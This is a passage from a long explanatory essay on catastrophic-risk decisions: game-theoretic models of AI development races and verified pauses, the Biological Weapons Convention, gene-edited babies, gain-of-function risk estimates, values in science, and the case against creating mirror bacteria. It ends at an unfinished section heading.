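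A 2026 forum post, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, calculates the threshold at which one game turns into the other. This threshold is the break-even probability, 11.1% here, and it does not depend on how bad losing the race is. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. A commenter objected that leaders who hope to escape aging might value winning as much as they fear catastrophe, which would raise the threshold to 50%.

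In a stag hunt, an agreement needs reassurance more than punishment. If the danger is 15%, a developer should refrain if it thinks the chance that its rival will build is below 29%, and inspections can provide that confidence. If the danger is 5%, inspections alone are not enough, because each side would cheat even if it were sure that the other was complying.

Developers may also fail to see the danger when they decide one step at a time. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which unsafe development earns more in every round, whatever the other player does. Over a whole race, two safe players earn 59 each, while two unsafe players earn 68 × (1 − *p*) each, where *p* is the chance that they lose everything because of the risk they have accumulated. Safe play is better for both once *p* exceeds about 13%, but a player who considers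 only the current round has no reason to switch to it.

### Races with more competitors

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams gain speed by neglecting safety. Each of *n* teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The teams' enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, when they do not care which team succeeds, to 1, when they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

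Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A small cut in safety, *ε*, raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also adds a risk of *ε* if the team wins, which happens one time in *n*. Gain and loss balance at

*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*),

or at full safety if that is above 1. More teams and more enmity therefore mean less safety. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give the following chances of disaster when *μ* is 2, so that skill can matter up to twice as much as neglecting safety.

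| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the model, information about rivals' progress makes these races more dangerous, because a leading team that knows a rival is close behind takes more risks to stay ahead. That is a reason for caution about publishing how close a race is. It doesn't count against inspections that let rivals see whether everyone has stopped, because every team in the model builds and chooses its safety level only once.

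Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more competitors increase the danger. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Above a certain market size, the firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would also hit a firm that had dropped out, so the firm may as well stay in and hope to win. In the invented example, a careful developer facing a reckless rival reasons in much the same way.

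This model also shows that a partial ban may not reduce the risk proportionally. Limits on computing power always slow the race, but in a market with few firms they can make the resulting AGI more dangerous, because the firms have less to spend on safety. But a firm that can convincingly commit to going slowly may lead its rivals to slow down too.

### The most optimistic developer decides

When many developers could build a technology, a ban fails if even one of them violates it. Suppose each rival has an independent 10% chance of underestimating the danger so badly that it goes ahead. The chance that at least one builds, *q*, is 10% with one rival. With six it is 1 − 0.9^6 = 47%, which is above the 44% limit, and with twenty it is 88%.

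*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that even if everyone in a group is trying to serve the common good, the group takes an action more often than it should when each person acts on their own judgment, because the person who most overestimates the action's value goes first. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this to auctions, where the winner often pays too much. The EA Forum gives leaks about weapons technology and the release of rabbits in Australia as examples, and suggests that people in this position discuss the decision first, decide as a group, or defer to the others.

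A ban replaces many separate judgments about whether to develop a technology with one. But a treaty binds only the countries that join, and those most optimistic about the technology are the least likely to join.

The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects to the idea's negative reputation and observes that people tend to bring it up when they want to stop someone else. If most people are too pessimistic about a useful invention, society benefits when one optimist tries it anyway. Like the proactionary principle, this defense of independent action does not hold if the first failure could be a catastrophe. The curse is also weaker than calculated if developers read the same research and make the same mistakes.

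### What rivals can see

Rivals who can watch each other can also respond, but the one-time games leave this out. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a fixed fraction *g* of their top speed. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's progress raises its own profits at a rate *α* and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate *β*.

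If the danger is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety, the outcome depends on how that danger compares with two cutoffs. Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms cannot sustain a slowdown. Between that and (1 − *g*)*α*, they may race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects of the other. Above the upper cutoff, a leader gains by slowing down at least briefly even if its rival never does, so permanent racing is not an equilibrium. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = ½, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 disasters per unit of time.

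Below the lower cutoff, firms earn more if they all race than if they all slow down. They count only their own lost profits, so they may be in this range even when a disaster would do far more harm to everyone else. In that case, a voluntary agreement among firms can't replace a law.

Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that cheats can hide a new model for some time before releasing it, and so build up a lead before its rival reacts. Between the two cutoffs, the slowdown lasts only if this delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting outside evaluators report on their unreleased models.

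Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), examines two firms that can each stop only once, and permanently. If each sees immediately when the other stops, and the danger eventually outweighs the profit from further progress, both stop by a definite point. If each takes too long to learn that the other has stopped, it is possible that neither ever stops, in which case disaster is certain. In the paper's numerical example, this is possible only if the average delay is 15 times as long as an unchecked race would last before disaster.

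When firms distrust each other, better monitoring doesn't always help until it is very good. Suppose, in the same example, that each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival would ever be willing to stop. Both may still stop together if news of the other's decision is slow. Faster news can prevent this, because each firm is tempted to wait until it sees the other stop. If news becomes faster still, each firm does better by stopping first, since a willing rival will follow almost at once.

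### How long rivals can keep up a pause

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies a verified pause in which two countries stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. The leader is six months ahead. The follower gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's ideas, but this source runs out as the follower catches up, so it would need 12 months to overtake the leader if only the leader stopped.

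In Gan's main example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country before monitoring costs, a race is worth 1.0, and a secret advance that succeeds is worth 3.2. If the other country discovers the advance in time, it restarts its own program and both are back in the race. A 32% chance of discovery is enough to remove the temptation, because

0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 = 2.5.

The pause becomes harder to sustain over time because computing power keeps doubling every six months. A secret program that starts later has more chips and catches up faster, even though the gap between the two countries' AI has not changed. The time it needs to catch up falls from 12 months to 8.6 after a year of the pause and to 5.7 after two years. Inspectors then have less time to find a violation, so both countries have to pay for more monitoring. The cost to each rises from 0.86 at the start to 1.5 at month 18.9,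 when it equals everything a country gains from the agreement, and after that neither will pay.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
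| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | It cannot start |

Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, and the dates are very sensitive to them. The dates are much less favorable if the payoffs use the scenario's own risks, in which a race from the start has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. Restarting the race would then be so dangerous that no one would believe a threat to do it until safety research had made some progress, and the pause could hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Even in the main example, a country that tried a secret advance would succeed 68% of the time, and an open race remains a possible outcome throughout.

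The direction of the result is more reliable than the dates. A prohibition has no end date, so in this model it will eventually fail if computing power keeps growing, unless monitoring gets cheaper or the agreement becomes more valuable. The AI Futures Project's proposed pause, one of several plans for a treaty on superintelligence, would last five years. The time limit in the model exists only because computing power grows, so freezing the supply of chips as well would remove it.

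### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bars its members from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. It does not provide for routine inspections. A country that suspects another of breaking it can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto an investigation.

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the treaty and then broke it. Its secret program, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat, employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but Western governments had no account from a senior insider until the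 scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989, 14 years after the treaty took effect. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the violation in 1992.

The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were lying. As in a stag hunt without inspections, one side's real restraint did not reassure the other. Negotiators tried to add inspections in the 1990s, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss violations and expose commercial and defense secrets. Gan's model doesn't account for the secrets that monitoring could expose.

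The convention failed to stop the largest biological weapons program in history, but it probably helped to keep other countries from developing such weapons. More than 180 countries have joined, and no government openly claims a right to biological weapons. The size of the convention's effect is uncertain, because many armed forces already doubted that the weapons were useful.

The Soviet violation does not show that the United States should have kept its program. The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons while the American program was running, and there is little reason to think that more American weapons would have made it stop. This resembles the case in which the rival builds regardless, where a broken ban was worth −80 and joining in −188.

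### Gene-edited babies

The norm against heritable human gene editing (changing embryos' DNA in ways that later generations can inherit) was looser than a treaty. Many countries prohibited it by law, and Chinese guidelines ruled it out. In 2015 the organizers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to go ahead until researchers had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed. Scientists who followed that statement were observing a moratorium that would end when those conditions were met, but nobody had defined the conditions precisely.

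In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third child from an edited embryo was born later. Most scientists condemned the experiment, partly because doctors already had safer ways to protect the children of men with HIV. Several foreign researchers had known of the plan, but none made it public. The case fits the unilateralist's curse well, since many laboratories had the necessary tools and the one that went ahead judged the benefits far more favorably than the rest.

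A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in 2019, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime. When the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced similar plans that year, Russia's health ministry called them premature, and he did not carry them out. In the five years after the twins' birth became public, no other scientist announced such a birth. The norm did not stop He Jiankui, but it probably helped to keep the practice from spreading.

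For gene editing, that is a fairly good result, because each violation affects a few children and perhaps their descendants. A ban that cuts violations from a hundred to one prevents about 99% of the harm. The same level of compliance would give almost no protection against a technology whose first use could cause the whole catastrophe.

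## From a risk assessment to a policy recommendation

The last of the seven steps is to turn the estimates into a recommendation, and risk assessors disagree about whether that is their job. Someone who gives a technology a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe could report only that estimate or also recommend against developing the technology. The Brookhaven physicists gave estimates but declined to name an acceptable limit. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists can keep the value judgments behind such a recommendation out of their estimates.

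### Can scientists report only probabilities?

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that scientists make an ethical judgment whenever they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and Rudner held that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, people should demand much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Six years before Compton's limit appeared in print, Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

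If Rudner is right, anyone who writes "this technology is safe" has already applied a limit on acceptable risk. In the invented example, an analyst who goes by expected value should accept "safe" as a reason to build only if the probability that the technology is safe exceeds 88.9%. That threshold comes from the sizes of the gain and the loss, so no experiment on the technology could determine it.

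Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses rather than accept or reject them, and leave decisions to the people who have to act. A doctor deciding whether to vaccinate a child needs more assurance that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus than a vet deciding whether to vaccinate a monkey, so no single verdict on the batch suits both. On this view, an analyst may report a 10% probability of harm but should not call a technology safe or recommend against developing it.

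Rudner had anticipated this answer. He thought that a scientist who reports 10% must accept the hypothesis that the probability is 10%, which again requires deciding that the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of belief is not the same as accepting a hypothesis about it. That is a good defense of private beliefs, but scientists who publish an assessment also have to choose which data to use and which models to trust.

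In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas discusses several groups of pathologists who examined the same slides of liver tissue from rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical, and counted different numbers of tumors. A pathologist who calls doubtful slides cancerous may cause needless regulation, and one who calls them harmless may leave people exposed. A judgment about which mistake is worse can therefore affect the data before anyone calculates a probability. Douglas argues that values may affect how much evidence scientists require but may not replace evidence.

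Gregor Betz (2013), in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal*, thinks scientists can avoid these judgments by hedging. A pathologist can report a range for the number of tumors, and an assessor who cannot choose between two models can give the results of both. But a fully hedged estimate may be useless for the decision. In the invented example, the break-even probability is 11.1%, so an estimate of "between 2% and 30%" doesn't show which option is better. Someone also has to decide which doubts are reasonable enough to widen the range.

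Under Jeffrey's position, a report on a possible catastrophe should leave out the recommendation, while under Rudner's it should state its standard of proof. Heather Douglas's position adds that the report should explain the choices behind its estimate. Betz's position allows a conditional recommendation, such as "anyone who considers the catastrophe eight times as bad as success is good should not build the technology if the probability of catastrophe is above 11.1%". Jeffrey would probably accept that sentence too, because the threshold follows arithmetically from the ratio. An analyst who accepts the ratio can also write "do not develop", provided readers can tell which parts of the recommendation rest on evidence and which on the analyst's values.

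### Two estimates of deaths from a laboratory accident

The US government has faced this problem over gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter pathogens in ways that may make them more dangerous, often to learn how natural ones might evolve. *COVID-19 and the gain of function debates* traces the dispute to two laboratories that created versions of H5N1 bird flu that spread more easily among mammals, hoping to help health officials recognize dangerous strains. The natural virus had killed most of the people known to have caught it, but rarely passed from one person to another. A US advisory board feared that the details would help someone make a weapon and asked the researchers to delay publication. In early 2012 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such work, but the pause lasted more than eight months.

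In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause and gave an example of the calculation they wanted officials to make. American laboratories with a high level of containment had reported four accidental infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. Models gave a 5 to 60% chance that one worker infected with a transmissible flu would start an uncontrolled outbreak. Past flu pandemics had infected 24 to 38% of the world's people, and a new strain might kill 1 to 60% of those it infected. With seven billion people alive, the lowest figures give

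0.2% × 5% × 24% × 7 billion × 1% ≈ 1,700 expected deaths per laboratory-year,

and the highest give

0.2% × 60% × 38% × 7 billion × 60% ≈ 1.9 million.

Lipsitch and Inglesby published a range of 2,000 to 1.4 million. They put the minimum for the pandemic itself at 2 million deaths, but multiplying their inputs gives about 17 million, so the 2 million is probably a slip for 20 million. They called the calculation illustrative and explained why it might be too high or too low. For example, it might be too high because laboratories that do this work often have extra protection, or too low because other countries may have weaker safety standards than the United States.

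Ron Fouchier led one of the two laboratories, at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), he started from the same accident records and concluded that an infection there would spread to other people less than once in 33 billion years. That is about 40 million times less often than the top of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range. The table breaks down the difference and includes Lipsitch and Inglesby's objections from *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015).

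| Fouchier's assumption | Divides the risk by | Lipsitch and Inglesby's objection |
|---|---|---|
| None of the four infections involved a virus, so the rate for viruses is below one in the same period | 4 | Seeing none is compatible with a rate of up to three |
| Ten people have access, compared with an average of 34 per laboratory | 3.4 | People with access spend very different amounts of time inside |
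| Sealed equipment, training and working in pairs prevent accidents | 10 | The number is arbitrary |
| Staff are vaccinated | 2.9 | Many workers in the accident records already had such protection |
| Staff take antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 | Same objection |
| Vaccinated and treated staff pass on less virus | 100 | 5 to 8 is more realistic, if anyone notices the infection |
| Exposed staff go into quarantine | 100 | No data support the number, and someone must notice the exposure |
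| The altered virus spreads less well among people | 2 | The purpose of the research was to learn about spread among people |

Fouchier gave no figure for expected deaths and thought a pandemic on the scale Lipsitch and Inglesby described was unrealistic. Even at 1.6 billion deaths, the most their inputs allow, his estimate implies only about 0.05 expected deaths a year. But whether the danger looks negligible depends on three numbers that nobody had measured. If we remove his factors for equipment and quarantine, and lower his factor for how much less virus treated staff pass on from 100 to 8, the result rises to about 600 expected deaths a year.

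A more basic weakness is that these safeguards protect people only if the accident happens inside the laboratory. In three recent incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff sent dangerous material out of containment because they wrongly believed it was harmless. Ord and colleagues' correction for faulty arguments therefore makes a large difference. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that Fouchier's argument fails, and the yearly risk is then 0.01% (the lowest in Lipsitch and Inglesby's calculation), the corrected risk is about 1 in 10 million, more than 3,000 times Fouchier's figure.

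None of this shows that Lipsitch and Inglesby's numbers are right. They agreed that better safeguards should lower a laboratory's estimated risk somewhat, but left the amount to impartial assessors. Part of their case against Fouchier is also a value judgment. They objected that using a factor of 10 for an unknown quantity violates the caution due to hazards with severe consequences. Fouchier called his assumptions conservative. The two sides disagreed about which error would be worse while they were still estimating the probability, as Rudner and Heather Douglas would have expected.

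### What the research would have to achieve

Lipsitch and Inglesby argued that this research should be credited only with the benefits it offers beyond what the same money would achieve if spent on safer flu research, vaccines or surveillance. The substitute in the invented example limited the benefits in the same way. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) derived a similar test from the Nuremberg Code, a founding statement of medical research ethics. Under the code, the humanitarian benefits of a dangerous experiment must offset its risks, and there must be no safer way to achieve them.

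On Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate of the risk, a laboratory would have to save about 1,700 more lives a year than the alternatives to offset the deaths expected from an accident. On Fouchier's estimate, one extra life every twenty years would be enough, even if the pandemic killed 1.6 billion people. With the two figures so far apart, nobody could predict the benefits well enough to settle whether they outweigh the risk.

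Doubts about whether the altered viruses would spread among people also lower both the expected harm and the expected benefit of the research. Suppose only one in four strains that spread among ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research, would be dangerous to people. The expected harm would fall to a quarter, but three out of four warnings based on the research would be false alarms. Lipsitch and Inglesby conclude that such doubts reduce the risk modestly but could cancel the benefit. Fouchier replies that animal studies can still reveal how viruses spread in general, as long as scientists check the results before applying them to people.

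In January 2015 Lipsitch went further than supporting a pause. He wrote that the work was "exceptionally risky and has little public health benefit" and should stop altogether, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Dangerous pathogen research should be stopped for good*. But the same summary also describes what should happen before the research is "allowed to continue", which makes the proposal sound more like a moratorium. The public could have judged the proposal more easily if he had said whether he meant a permanent ban or a moratorium.

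### Where numbers gave way to judgment

The 2014 pause suspended funding and was meant to last until the government had studied the risks and benefits and adopted a new policy. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, hired the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to do the study. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that Gryphon put the yearly chance of a pandemic from an accident in this kind of research at 0.002% to 0.1% for the whole United States. The top of that range is about what Lipsitch and Inglesby had calculated for a single laboratory. Gryphon judged deliberate misuse to be about as serious a risk as accidents, which doubles the total. If three-quarters of the research takes place abroad, the worldwide risk is four times the US total, or 0.016% to 0.8% a year.

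Gryphon assessed the benefits mostly in words, so nobody could subtract the risks from them. NIH also commissioned an ethical analysis, *Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), from the philosopher Michael Selgelid, who noted that the accident estimates diverge widely and that the probability of misuse is hard to estimate. He proposed principles for judging experiments but did not set a risk limit. The principles include requiring benefits in proportion to the risks, having researchers reduce the risks as far as they can, and making decisions democratically.

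In its May 2016 recommendations, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government on gain-of-function research, concluded that only a small share of these studies needed extra oversight, and that some should not go ahead because their benefits would not justify their risks. The board did not say how large a risk was too large. It had to use judgment to weigh a range of probabilities against benefits that nobody had measured.

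The US health department's 2017 framework required reviewers to judge, project by project, whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method would work equally well. NIH lifted the moratorium that December, replacing it with managed development. The government broadened the rules in 2024, but an executive order superseded them in May 2025. The University of Maine told its researchers that, under the order, NIH would end funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in certain foreign countries and suspend that funding everywhere else until a new policy was ready.

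That policy, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, came out in July 2026. It bars federal funding for research that has a "substantial risk" of any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment, if this could have significant negative consequences for society. An independent body will review borderline projects. The ban has no end date, so it is a prohibition on funding, but privately funded work remains legal, and officials acknowledge that they would need new legislation to change that.

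The policy gives no probability for "substantial risk". It defines a "potential" outcome as one that experts would expect with "non-trivial likelihood". The ban covers harms far smaller than a catastrophe, including losses of farm trade and a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals. The opening paragraph describes research that nobody should undertake "in any circumstance", but a footnote to the definition contains an instruction to weigh the benefits of new medical countermeasures against the possible harm. Researchers cannot tell from the text whether the absolute ban or the weighing of benefits applies to their case.

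Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, thinks the policy could prove too lax or too strict, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu (2026). Huxiu also reports that about half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the ban would leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks, and one of its officers told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer facilities instead (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Agencies had until mid-November 2026 to issue detailed guidance. At that time, Harvard Medical School still listed the suspended projects as waiting for NIH's own requirements.

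### What an expected-value sum leaves out

Even if everyone had agreed on the probabilities and death tolls, they might still have disagreed about the ban. The philosopher Thomas Douglas, in *An Expected-Value Approach to the Dual-Use Problem*, considers research that people could use for good or for harm. In his example, a project has a 50% chance of leading to a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives and a 5% chance of enabling a terrorist attack that kills 100,000. The expected result is

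0.5 × 5,000 − 0.05 × 100,000 = −2,500 lives,

so the sum counts against the project unless the chance of an attack is below 2.5%. If other scientists might make the same discovery anyway, the project adds less harm and less benefit than these figures suggest.

The sum counts only lives. It leaves out the value of knowledge for its own sake, the privacy people would lose to new security measures after an attack, and whether the benefits and harms fall fairly on different groups. A better unit could include more. Health economists, for instance, count years of healthy life, which cover illness as well as death. Rights are harder to include, because someone who believes governments have no right to censor scientific papers is not claiming that censorship is as bad as some number of deaths.

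According to many moral theories, how someone contributes to a harm also matters. The scientist in the example foresees an attack but does not intend it, and the terrorist is the main wrongdoer. Some people would therefore give the attack less weight in the scientist's decision than if they counted only the deaths. This argument is much weaker for accidents, where no terrorist shares the blame, and Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate covers only accidents.

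Thomas Douglas does not decide whether these objections succeed, but he argues that even if they do, expected value can remain the default, and anyone who wants to depart from it should give a reason. Regulators could calculate expected value while scientists follow simple rules, since working out every case takes time and researchers may be biased toward their own projects. He leaves open whether experts or elected politicians should have the final say.

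Freedom of inquiry is a good reason to tolerate some risk, but few people would accept that it includes a right to endanger millions of others. It has more influence on what kind of ban is acceptable than on whether to have one. Stopping an experiment restricts scientists less than forbidding them to publish or discuss an idea. The 2026 policy partly reflects this, since it generally allows purely computational research.

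### What a sound report should state

A reader who disagrees with a recommendation should be able to find the number or the value judgment responsible. For that, a report needs to include five things, illustrated here with the invented example:

1. **The probability range and its basis.** The danger is 5 to 15%, with a best estimate of 10%. These are expert judgments, because the technology has no track record.
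2. **The break-even probability.** It is 11.1%, which lies inside the range, so the evidence does not settle whether building is better than never building.
3. **The value judgment that tips the result.** The analyst treats the catastrophe as eight times as bad as success is good. At the best estimate of 10%, anyone who puts the ratio above nine should prefer never building to building without safeguards.
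4. **A ranking of the options, including a ban that some developers break.**
5. **The evidence that would reverse the verdict.** Officials must review the 2026 US policy at least every four years, but it names no finding that would lift the ban.

The ranking below uses the 10% estimate and some earlier figures. Safeguards cost 20 and halve the danger, and the moratorium lasts until the technology passes a test that misses one danger in ten. A rival whose version has an expected value of −80 may break either kind of ban, but gives up if the careful developer builds the technology first.

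| Option | Nobody breaks the ban | 30% chance that the rival breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Managed development | +35 | +35 |
| Conditional moratorium | +73 | +27 |
| Unrestricted development | +10 | +10 |
| Prohibition | 0 | −24 |

If the rival has a 30% chance of breaking the ban, the report should recommend managed development. The moratorium would be the better choice if inspections cut this chance below about 25%. It would also be better if evidence showed that the danger is above about 12%, because the safeguards only halve the danger, while the test catches nine dangers out of ten. Prohibition would be the best choice if the test and the safeguards both proved useless and the danger were above about 14%.

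## The case against creating mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria may come close to the case in which prohibition is the best option. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had spent years working toward such an organism, recommended that nobody create one. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), a short article in *Science*, sets out the argument alongside a 299-page technical report.

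### What a mirror bacterium would be

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. Evolution works in small steps and could not reverse them all at once, so a mirror bacterium could come only from a laboratory.

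No laboratory can make a mirror bacterium yet. Chemists have made mirror versions of some large proteins and long stretches of DNA, but nobody has assembled even an ordinary living cell from nonliving parts. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026), from the US policy research organization RAND, estimates that scientists might be able to develop mirror life in 10 to 30 years.

The danger arises because molecules recognize each other by shape. Immune cells detect ordinary bacteria with receptors that are themselves handed, then cut up the bacteria's proteins and display the pieces, which helps the body make antibodies. Experiments show that mirror proteins resist this cutting and do not reliably trigger antibodies. Bacteria regularly slip through the skin and the gut, and a healthy immune system clears them. Adamala and colleagues fear that mirror bacteria would instead multiply, and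 in an unusually wide range of host species. In soil and water, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them, and many predators might not be able to eat them.

Mirror bacteria would also have a weakness, since much of the food in nature would have the wrong handedness for them. Adamala and colleagues respond that some nutrients have no handedness, and that common bacteria such as *E. coli* can grow on those alone. Michael Kay, a co-author, still told University of Utah Health (2024) that there was "a real possibility" that mirror bacteria would struggle to find enough to eat.

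### How the authors reached their verdict

*No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) describes a 2019 meeting where about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists chose mirror bacteria as an idea that the US National Science Foundation should fund. John Glass, who attended and later signed the warning, recalls that no immunologist was there. A few years later, specialists from other fields looked into the danger, intending to disprove it. The immunologist Timothy Hand was not worried at first, because mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape. He changed his mind when he saw that the immune system must first detect an invader, and that this step depends on the handedness of the invader's molecules.

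"Confronting risks of mirror life", a 2024 paper in *Science*, could not rule out that a mirror bacterium would spread through many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Even one that infected fewer species could do irreversible harm.

They then considered whether safeguards could make the work acceptable. Engineers could design mirror bacteria to need a nutrient found only in laboratories, but evolution or human error might defeat this safeguard, and accidents happen even in high-containment laboratories. Deliberate misuse is even harder to prevent. Two members of the group explain in Think Global Health that mirror bacteria might be made safe but not secure, because other people could remove the safeguards. Drugs and resistant crops might protect some people and fields, but nobody could deploy them throughout the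 world's ecosystems.

The benefits of creating mirror bacteria are small. Their main practical use would be to manufacture mirror molecules, which could make long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Chemists can already make these molecules without a mirror cell, and companies are testing several in patients, including one for a type of brain cancer.

Adamala and colleagues conclude that nobody should create mirror organisms "unless compelling evidence emerges" that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They recommend barring research that aims to create mirror bacteria, and barring the production of a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They say that research on individual mirror molecules and most work on building ordinary cells from scratch should continue.

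### A verdict without a probability

The article gives no probability of catastrophe, and Kay said there was not enough information for a definitive estimate. Collider physicists could use the record of natural collisions to assess risk, but biologists have no similar record because, as far as anyone knows, mirror bacteria have never existed in nature.

The verdict can stand without a number if the benefits are small enough. Suppose that the technology in the invented example is a mirror bacterium, and that chemists can supply 99 of the 100 units of gain by safer means. Creating the bacterium then adds only 1 unit if it is safe and loses 899 if it is dangerous. The break-even probability falls from 11.1% to

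1 / (1 + 899) ≈ 0.11%.

If the catastrophe were a loss of 1,000,000 instead of 800, the break-even probability would fall from 11.1% to about one in 10,000. An estimate of "between 2% and 30%", which was useless when the break-even point was 11.1%, would then be enough to decide against development, because even 2% is far above the new break-even point.

"Cannot rule out" is still too weak a reason on its own, since nobody could strictly rule out strangelets either. There has to be some reason to think the danger exceeds the break-even point. Suppose a mirror bacterium escapes, and causes a catastrophe only if it can grow in the wild, evade immune systems and withstand predators and competitors. If each of these had an independent chance of one in two, the chance of all three would be one in eight. If each had a chance of one in ten, the chance of all three would be 0.1%, roughly the break-even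 point. These chances are invented, but they suggest that a skeptic has to doubt each step strongly, not just a little.

The 2024 forum post *Moderately skeptical of risks of mirror biology* puts the risk at about 10%. Its writer, who is not a biologist, had thought the risk was practically zero before reading the report, and kept the new estimate that low partly because earlier scares, such as self-copying nanomachines, had come to nothing. The post adds that a new risk put at 10% will probably look smaller later. That is true, because a well-judged 10% risk should turn out to be a false alarm nine times in ten, but it is no reason to lower the estimate today. The writer still agreed with the report's recommendations, because the downside is so large and the benefits seem so limited.

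The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records a more absolute argument from a September 2025 workshop. The microbiologist Michael Imperiale proposed judging risky experiments by whether they would clearly benefit humanity, whether a safer method could answer the same question, and whether researchers could do the work safely. Gerald Epstein of RAND objected that this was insufficient "if the risk is credibly ending multicellular life on Earth". Imperiale agreed that no benefit could be large enough in that case. The argument therefore depends on what counts as credible, which was the point in dispute. Gardiner's conditions for planning around the worst case also require a realistic threat. They fit mirror bacteria fairly well because people would give up so little by not creating them.

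### Meetings, refusals and a call for a moratorium

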